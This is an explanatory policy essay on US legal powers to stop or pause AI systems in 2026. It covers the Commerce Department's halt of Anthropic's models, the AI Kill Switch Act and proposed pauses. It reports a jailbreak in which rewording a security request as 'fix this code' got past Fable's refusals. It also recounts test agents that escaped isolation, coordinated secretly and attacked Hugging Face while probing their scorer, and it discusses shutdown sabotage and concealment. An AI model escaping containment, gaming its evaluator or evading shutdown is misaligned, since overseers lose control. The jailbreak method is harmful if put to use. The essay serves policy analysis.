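In 2026 the Department of Energy began applying Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to data centers. The department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c): PJM Interconnection (PJM) Order No. 202-26-06* (2026) summarizes an order issued in January during a winter storm. The order let PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the mid-Atlantic region, tell data centers and other large users to run their backup generators. PJM could do this only as a last resort, around the point when it would otherwise have to cut off ordinary customers. The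 order lasted five days. The department issued similar orders in May, June, July and September.

The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions* (2026) announced another for October 13 to 16, when many power plants were closed for maintenance. The department estimated that the country had more than 35 gigawatts of unused backup generation.

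These orders are fairly well designed. They respond to a shortage that engineers can measure, PJM applied for each one, and each has an end date. But section 202(c) doesn't require an application, and in 2025 the energy secretary used it without one to keep a Michigan coal plant open. The main concern with PJM's orders is how often they recur. One unit of a Maryland power plant got permission to run beyond its normal limit, used up its remaining hours in the summer heat, and then got a renewed order from November 18 to the end of the year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026). If demand from data centers keeps growing faster than supply, emergency orders may become a normal part of running the grid.

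Some of these orders, described in news reports as curtailing data centers, curtailed only their use of the grid. They were meant to free up electricity for other customers while the data centers kept running on their own generators. An order to take a data center off the grid therefore doesn't necessarily stop the AI systems inside it.

### Why officials could not quickly pull the plug

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, studied whether American officials could cut the power to an AI system that had escaped human control. In this white paper from Brown University, published on October 28, they conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do it fast enough. They arrange the possible responses as a ladder of six steps:

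1. The developer, or the company using the system, detects the problem and monitors it.
2. The developer or a cloud provider voluntarily disconnects the system from networks and cancels its access to accounts.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data center's operator shuts down the facility.
5. Network companies cut the facility's connections under compulsion.
6. A utility, the grid operator or the government cuts off the electricity.

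Cutting the power comes last because it is the most costly and least precise step. Private companies can take the first four steps on their own authority, and in most cases they presumably would. The legal difficulty arises when a developer refuses for commercial or legal reasons, when the people responsible can't agree in time that the system is out of control, or when the developer has no power to act. In the paper's hypothetical example, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data center space. If that system starts breaking into hospitals' networks and extracting payments, the original developer has no operational control over it.

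Colgan and colleagues think the government would then realistically need a court order to compel the data center's operator, and getting one would take time. At the fifth step, officials would need to reach many separate network companies, using legal powers that the paper calls "ill-suited, untested, or both". At the sixth, backup power could keep the facility running, as it did in two recent cases when data centers lost their grid connection.

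The laws in the table help explain the paper's conclusion. The Energy Department has used section 202(c) to keep electricity flowing, and using it to cut off one customer to stop a computer program would rest on a new and doubtful reading of the law. IEEPA covers only transactions that involve a foreign interest. The Defense Production Act might support an order to the data center, but a utility's lawyers could reasonably want a judge's opinion before disconnecting a customer on that basis. Many officials might have some authority, but none has a power that clearly fits.

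How much this delay matters depends on the case. In the paper's example, the harm builds over several weeks before anyone notices, so a court that acted within days could still prevent much of it. A few days would be far too long if a system could move to other computers in the meantime, but Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power probably wouldn't work then either. Their argument is about moderately dangerous systems in a known location. Ordinary law can also reach AI models. The Federal Trade Commission has reached settlements that required companies to delete models built with illegally collected data.

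They set aside the worst emergencies because officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles in those cases. Plan D-Minus relied on much the same assumption when it fell back on the president's inherent powers. The prediction may be realistic, but it means that the lack of a clear legal power would restrain officials most in moderate emergencies and least in extreme ones, where a mistaken order could also do the most damage.

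The paper also criticizes current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how anyone would carry out that decision. Cold War planners had thought about this problem, and their plans included code words and sealed envelopes. Today, a data center operator or utility ordered to shut down an AI system would first have to find out whether the sender had the authority to give the order.

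## What happened when the government ordered Anthropic to cut access in June 2026?

On Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest AI models. By 10 p.m. the company had switched both off for everyone. This was the first known halt order against a frontier model. Anthropic controlled the models and chose to obey, so the order avoided the practical problems of cutting off a rogue system. The dispute was over whether officials had a good enough reason for the order and whether export law allowed it.

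### From voluntary review to a halt order

Ten days earlier, Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, largely in response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, companies could ask whether a model they were developing was a "covered frontier model", let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities.

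The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, calls the administration's later actions a "stark contradiction" of this promise. They did contradict it politically, but probably not legally, because the provision only kept the order itself from creating a licensing power, and another clause preserved whatever authority agencies already had.

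On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested and approved Fable before its release.

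Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take its warning seriously. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, and Fortune (2026) reports that the models were offline less than five hours later. News reports mention a 90-minute deadline, but it is unclear whether that ran from the letter or from an earlier demand.

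The order was in writing, though some commentators have claimed otherwise. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the evening it received the order, describes the letter and gives the minute it arrived. Reuters saw a copy by Monday, and Bloomberg published the text on Tuesday. The confusion may come from Anthropic's complaint in the same statement that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the jailbreak. As late as October, the law professor Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, called the directive unpublished and its legal basis unstated, although Lutnick's letter names two legal provisions.

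### Why Americans lost access too

Lutnick's order applied "until further notice" (Bloomberg, 2026). It required Anthropic to get a license before providing either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The term covers everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so it included a customer in Toronto, a visiting student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own researchers.

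The order did not mention American users, but the only safe way to comply was to cut off everybody. Anthropic could not reliably check people's nationality in real time, the order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for violations. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

Officials may have wanted this outcome. Peter Swire, a law professor, told Scientific American that "their real goal was to block use by everyone, Americans included". The administration's own account, in which officials had first asked Anthropic to fix Fable or withdraw it altogether, supports his view. Officials also began restoring access by approving particular organizations instead of telling Anthropic to check users' nationality.

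Export law gives the government no general power over what an American company sells to Americans. If Swire is right, officials used a rule about foreigners to get a domestic shutdown that they probably could not have ordered directly.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Lutnick's legal reason in the letter was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, gave a fuller public explanation the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks claimed that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model. Sacks said the government had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic patched the flaw.

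These two explanations are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbroken public model as easily as anyone else. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that officials also had a separate worry about Mythos, which they thought had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

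Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was. In its June 12 statement, it said the technique had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any jailbreak. It also argued that no company could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak could force a recall, because nobody knows how to make a model that resists every jailbreak. But it did not object to halt orders in principle. Two days before the letter, Amodei had published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Anthropic objected that this order did not come from a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

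Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) gives more evidence and concedes that, in one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But every other model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. Less capable models, one of them Chinese, also found the flaws Fable had found. If these findings are right, cutting access to Fable did little to stop an attacker who wanted to do what the Amazon researchers had done.

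Anthropic also asked Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, to review the finding. According to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), the researchers took open-source code with known vulnerabilities, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security problems. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. Fortune (2026) reports that Moussouris agreed the jailbreak was easy but thought Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Most of defenders' work is finding and fixing flaws, so a model that can't be asked to fix code is not much use to them.

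By June 14, more than 80 security experts had signed an open letter against the restrictions, arguing that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders. Fortune (2026) later counted more than 125 signatories, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and a former AI officer at the National Security Agency.

Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, took the danger more seriously but still opposed the shutdown. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Krikorian was inclined to believe officials who had seen the threat briefings, but thought the order could only delay the danger, not make people safe. Other companies' models were not far behind. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated multi-step cyberattack in two of ten attempts, and an earlier version of Mythos did so in three. Meanwhile, Mozilla's Firefox team had fixed 271 bugs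 that Mythos found in a single release of the browser.

The public evidence favors Anthropic's account of how dangerous the jailbreak was. It is much less clear whether the company refused to cooperate, because neither side has published a record of their conversations. Sacks was right that the problem could be patched. Within three weeks, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Officials may have had other evidence that they could not share, but they never published a technical finding, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was a sensible precaution or a response to a false alarm.

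### Was using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, the same tool the Commerce Department had used in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales. Such a letter applies to one company, and the department can send it without first writing a general rule or asking for public comments.

The letter relied on a regulation on exports that carry an unacceptable risk of helping military intelligence in certain countries, and on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

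Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the authority plausible but thought it depended on what the government was controlling:

- **The model's weights.** These fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable, so controlling them would mainly affect foreign employees.
- **Dangerous answers.** The rules cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, which might include some hacking tools. An answer that helped someone build such a tool could arguably count.
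- **Any use of the model.** This is the weakest basis, because the government has not traditionally treated remote use of American software as an export. To justify a ban this broad, it would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to allow any foreign access at all.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts more doubt on whether access counts as an export. Under export rules, giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of the technology. A Fable user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

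The government's best reply would probably be to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese companies of doing this to its models. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Under the rules, sharing object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The theory about dangerous answers also gives the government little support, because Lutnick restricted the models themselves and not particular answers.

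The department's past statements also weaken its case. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department said that remote use of software was not an export. The opinions were still on its website in June. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The military intelligence rule also applies only to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered the entire world, including allies.

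Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Rozenshtein, writing the day before the letter became public, already doubted that using a model was an export. Now that the letter is available, those who doubt this seem to have the better argument, at least about ordinary users.

No court decided whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, a software company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order vacated, The Next Web (2026) reports. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane. The government therefore never had to defend the doubtful legal theory it had used to get a worldwide shutdown.

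### How access came back

Anthropic's staff met with officials almost every day after the order. On June 26, Lutnick sent a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Anthropic's foreign employees could also use Mythos 5 again, but Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organizations "at any time".

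On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the risk (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

By then Anthropic had promised to give government officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, assign staff to joint research, and provide computing power for government testing. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic may have wanted to do it anyway. But it made these commitments while the government was deciding whether to let it sell its best product. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, adds that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a continuing fight with the administration could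 have interfered with those plans.

Perez praises the staged return because most laws about stopping AI systems do not cover restarting them. That is a fair point, and restoring access to defenders first was sensible. But Anthropic did not know in advance what it would have to do to get the order lifted. The conditions emerged in private talks, so the next company to receive such a letter will not know what to expect either.

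### OpenAI's voluntary delay

On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned a general release, but the government asked it to start with a small group. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), about 20 companies got access, all with the government's approval. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company agreed because this seemed the best route to a wider release, but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared the general release on July 8.

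OpenAI's cooperation was legally voluntary, as the company said, but the government had just shut down its main competitor's best models. The Center for American Progress argues that the export order was an implicit threat to every other developer and created a licensing system in practice. No public document proves that OpenAI agreed out of fear, and it had already been discussing its plans with officials. Still, few companies would have been eager to refuse such a request two weeks after the Anthropic order.

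An informal request is also harder to challenge than an order. There was no letter for a customer to challenge in court and no legal provision for lawyers to dispute. The government delayed GPT-5.6 by about 12 days without having to show it had any authority to do so.

### Trigger, decision, reach, end and review

On June 18, four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the order. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which shows how much was unclear even to Congress.

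The government issued the order because it judged that the models might end up helping foreign military intelligence. It could say the same of almost any capable model with foreign users. The House members asked what evidence supported the judgment and whether officials had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

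Lutnick signed the order, but the White House was involved from the start, and the members had to ask who could decide to restore access. The order formally applied only to foreigners, but it effectively cut off everyone, including allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight".

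The order had no end date, and the members asked what criteria Lutnick would use to lift it. They also asked whether the department had followed the notice and consultation process that the 2018 law requires it to complete before controlling an emerging technology. No judge or outside expert had to review the decision before it took effect, and the order ended before anyone could have reviewed it properly.

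### Echoes of the Cold War, and two differences

Parts of this episode resemble Cold War practice. The FBI did not tell people why they were on the Security Index, and Anthropic similarly had to work out the government's reasons from conversations and from a report it believed was the basis for the order. Officials in both periods also stretched the law to cover problems it was not written for. Lyndon Johnson used the Korean War emergency to limit American investment abroad, and Lutnick used a rule about foreign military intelligence in a dispute over the safeguards on a consumer product. In both cases, the legal wording left the executive broad discretion.

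But the order to Anthropic was public within hours, whereas people on the Security Index generally did not know the list existed. Anthropic could object, experts could examine the jailbreak, and a customer could sue. The order also ended in less than three weeks, while Harry Truman's 1950 emergency was still in force 23 years later.

Neither difference came from a legal safeguard. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public learned about this one because Anthropic announced it. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might have kept quiet. The order ended quickly because both sides wanted it to. Anthropic was losing business, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. If the target had been less valuable, or the government more patient, the ban could have continued indefinitely, because the order applied "until further notice."

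### The unpublished framework

The voluntary framework that Trump ordered in June was due at the start of August. On August 3 the White House said it had met the deadline, but it would not say what the framework contained. The administration had given Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a draft to comment on. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

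People briefed at White House meetings on August 4 described some details of the framework to reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It applies to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, developers would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it. Several officials would take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

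Open models, which anyone can download, are excluded. This avoids restrictions that would be hard to enforce after release, but the government could never recall these models if it found a problem. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were almost ready for release, not early versions. The near-final versions are the ones the public would use, but changing a model that late would be more expensive for the company.

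The government has a reasonable case for classifying its hacking tests, since a company could train its model to do well on a published test without making it any safer. But that does not explain why the government should hide who reviews a model or how a company can object. Participating companies can read the framework, whereas not even Congress is known to have seen the presidential emergency action documents (PEADs). Other developers, allied governments and the public have to rely on leaks to learn what the framework says. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly give political allies early access to a powerful model or hold back a rival company's release. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out.

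The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Even people who had dealt with it were unsure how a company should approach the government, who would have access to the company's models, and which models the framework covered. One told Axios on September 9 that the definition of a covered model amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop*, 2026).

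## What new powers to halt or pause AI have been proposed?

In June 2026 officials used an export rule to halt two Anthropic models, because no law clearly gave them the power to halt a dangerous AI system. Members of Congress, researchers and the AI companies themselves have proposed two kinds of alternatives. Some would let the government halt a particular system that has misbehaved, and others would pause the development of all the most capable systems. A good case for halt orders doesn't necessarily justify a pause, because a halt order needs evidence about one system, while a pause depends on a forecast about a whole technology.

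### The AI Kill Switch Act

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards reduced. According to Perez, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate, set up a message board and reached the open internet. About 700 joined the attack. Investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's automated scorer worked.

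Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The break-in prompted the bill's introduction but probably didn't shape its contents, since the sponsors' draft is dated July 13.

The bill applies to AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at American cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Within 90 days, the Department of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off some or all of its users, and shut it down. The department would also consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to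 an earlier version.

This duty is the easiest part of the bill to defend. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, pointed out in Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Congress also applied a similar idea in 1893, when it required interstate railroads to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control the train's speed.

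The more controversial part lets the secretary of homeland security issue halt orders after a "covered incident". Any of four things would count:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
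- It enters a "loss-of-control scenario", which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill gives four examples of loss of control: an AI system disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and getting unauthorized access to its own weights.

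The secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order the company to take action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had obeyed. The department would then verify its compliance. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

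This trigger is better than the one officials used in June because the secretary must find that an incident has already happened. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic relied instead on what foreign intelligence services might do. The government still would not have to wait for a disaster, since three of the four kinds of incident can occur before anyone gets hurt.

### What the bill would cover, and what it would miss

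The bill's definition of loss of control is very broad. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text does not limit the power to such systems. An agent that changed one of its own safety settings without permission would qualify even if its developer noticed within minutes and no harm followed. AI models fairly often pursue unintended goals in small ways, so a secretary who wanted to act against a company could probably find a covered incident. The main protection would be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

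The bill is too narrow in other ways. The four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test. Lawyers could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company could reply that the agents were still working on their assigned evaluation. The bill also covers only technology that a company offers to others, and one of the models involved was unreleased.

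The revenue test causes a similar problem. Read literally, it excludes any model that was not on sale the year before, so the law would not have covered Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. The department could fix this, because the bill tells it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology every year. But then the department that issues the orders would also decide which companies have to obey them.

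The bill does not reach far beyond the developer either. The mid-sized company that runs the rogue system in Colgan and colleagues' example might earn too little to be covered, and the bill gives the department no new power over data centers or network providers. It therefore does little to make it easier to cut off a system whose operator won't cooperate.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

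*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) raises the strongest objection to kill-switch proposals: it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use the power, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

The Kill Switch Act gives the decision to the secretary, who must consult two other officials but doesn't need their agreement. The bill is much weaker on evidence. It requires only that the secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred, with no standard of proof or independent test. Deciding whether a model has concealed an "intention" would be especially hard, since researchers still disagree about how to tell what a model is trying to do.

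The secretary would have to report each order to Congress, including the determination behind it. That would be an improvement on what happened in June, when four House members had to write to Lutnick to ask for the evidence. But the bill sets no deadline for the report, does not require the department to publish it, and exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws. Some of those submissions would need protection, because details of an unfixed weakness could help attackers. Still, the government could again halt a model without the public learning whether it had a good reason.

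The bill gives a company 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to decide, and a request not answered by then counts as refused. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, and a model can lose most of its commercial value in the time a normal appeal takes.

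The Kill Switch Act gives a right of review only to the company that receives an order, not to its customers. In June the only lawsuit against the halt order came from a customer, a company that used Fable. The omission could also affect individuals, because once an incident has occurred, the secretary can order a company to suspend particular users whom the department considers likely to break the law or the product's terms of service. Those users might have grounds to sue under other laws, but the bill does not require anyone to tell them why they lost access.

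An order has no end date. The bill does not require the secretary to withdraw it once the company has fixed the problem, and does not say what the company must show to restart the model. The company might eventually get the order lifted on grounds of proportionality, because a permanent shutdown is hard to justify after the problem is fixed, but a court would have to enforce that.

Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its current term ends in early January. As of late November, it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. On November 18, House Democrats chose Lieu as their next caucus chair, the party's fourth-ranking House post, so the idea is likely to return even if this bill fails.

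### How often does anyone stop a harmful AI system?

Perez tried to measure this using about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different companies independently classified the incidents, following a protocol Perez had fixed in advance, and the study kept 1,213 of them. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of those incidents.

That doesn't mean that a halt order would have helped in 80 percent of cases. Some harms are complete before anyone notices them, as when a chatbot gives someone one piece of bad advice. Perez therefore also asked what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible. For informational, economic and societal harms, the main gap was legal or institutional: nobody had clear authority to act. For physical harms and for agents, it was mostly technical, because nobody had a working way to stop the system. (Language models made these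 judgments too, so the finer distinctions are less certain than the overall count.)

People who fear loss of control worry most about agents, so this result supports the first half of the Kill Switch Act, the requirement to build and maintain shutdown controls, more than the second, the power to order a shutdown. An order would do little if the company couldn't carry it out, but developers could use the controls on their own initiative even if no secretary ever issued an order.

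Even a working stop control and clear authority to use it may not be enough. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez uses the case to argue that stopping a machine depends on people recognizing the danger and knowing that they should act. Both would be harder if an AI system's operators disagreed about whether anything was wrong.

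Existing rules give them little guidance. Perez examined forty laws and other governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found that only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a "stop" button or something similar, but it doesn't specify who may press it or what to do if the system resists. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when to restart. The Kill Switch Act would do better than most on preserving evidence, but it doesn't fully explain when to restart either.

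Perez recommends a duty to maintain stopping controls at every point where someone could halt an AI agent. The proposal would also give the government emergency authority over infrastructure such as cloud services, give independent evaluators access to the evidence, and require backup arrangements for when a stop fails. The infrastructure power would help when a developer had lost control of its system. It is also the riskiest part of the proposal, because many unrelated customers share a cloud provider, and a mistaken order to the provider could cut off far more people than a mistaken order to one developer.

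### Preparing without a new power to halt anything

RAND, a research organization that also advised the government on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, published Somani and colleagues' 2025 proposals for responding to loss-of-control emergencies. They divide the response into detecting an incident, escalating it to people who can act, and containing it. Much of their advice is to agree in advance on what counts as loss of control, which warning signs to watch for, and when a company should alert the government. They also want companies and officials to work out containment plans before an emergency.

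The Hugging Face break-in supports this approach. Hugging Face's own security team and software detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later. No government order was involved, and nobody could have issued one to OpenAI before knowing it was responsible. Better monitoring and a quick way for the two companies to share information would have been more useful than a legal shutdown power. The 15 days that the Kill Switch Act allows for reporting an incident therefore look far too long.

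But preparation alone depends on cooperation. If a company disagreed with the government about whether its model was dangerous, a hotline and a shared plan would not settle the dispute. A plan would most need an agreed threshold for an emergency response, which Somani and colleagues found missing. Governments might spend years on exercises and still leave the hardest decision to whoever is in office when an incident occurs. Even so, preparation is the proposal least open to abuse, and any of the others would require most of it.

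### Sanders's emergency, and the proposed pause

On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared on the Senate floor that AI was a national emergency. The declaration had no legal effect because only the president can declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). No vote followed the speech. Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, described the declaration as part of a political strategy built around human survival and a ban on superintelligence.

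A declaration by Donald Trump would not have paused AI either, because it would activate only existing powers, none of which Congress wrote for that purpose. Sanders seems to have understood this, because the speech called on Congress to act.

Sanders wants to pass the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he wrote with Representative Greg Casar and which reached the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes two main measures: a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, and a pause on "advanced AI development" until a new cabinet-level agency is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke either rule could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

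Giella (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Senator Sanders admitted experts' fears might be misplaced but would "rather be safe than sorry". If there is a modest chance that the next generation of models could permanently escape human control, a delay of a few years seems a small sacrifice. Many voters appear to agree. Frazier and Klaassen cite a September poll in which half of American adults thought AI development should pause.

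The definition of superintelligence is a serious weakness. It includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, says in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models already write most of the code at major AI companies and have made similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. A prosecutor could argue that models now on sale meet the definition. Since the new agency would also supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems, the law might require companies to destroy products that millions of people use. The September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes superintelligence more narrowly, as systems that "surpass human intelligence".

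The pause would last until a government agency exists and has written rules, so a developer could not end it by making its models safer. It would continue if Congress delayed funding, the Senate refused to confirm a director, or lawsuits held up the rules. An administration that disliked the pause could end it quickly by issuing weak rules. The summary includes no final date or technical test that would prevent either outcome.

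An American pause would also leave developers in other countries free to continue. Sanders and Casar would make it national policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere, but the domestic pause would apparently begin without waiting for other countries to agree. Supporters can reply that the pause would still slow frontier AI development for a while because the leading companies are American. That is probably true, but the pause would become less useful the longer it lasted without China's participation.

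Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterms, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. That makes hearings likely. The bill is much less likely to become law, since it would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

### Can companies slow down together?

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked for something less drastic. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", mainly asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The signatories included Amodei and senior scientists from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

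*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement asked for the means to slow down if that ever became necessary. It did not call for an immediate slowdown. This made it easy to sign, because people who disagreed about whether to slow down could still agree that it should be possible. The statement also did not specify who would decide when a slowdown was necessary.

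The companies' main difficulty is that each would prefer the others to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might be better off if everyone slowed down, but a company that slows down alone falls behind, and one that continues while the rest slow down gets ahead. Each therefore has a reason to continue whatever the others do. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in September that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement might be hard to reach.

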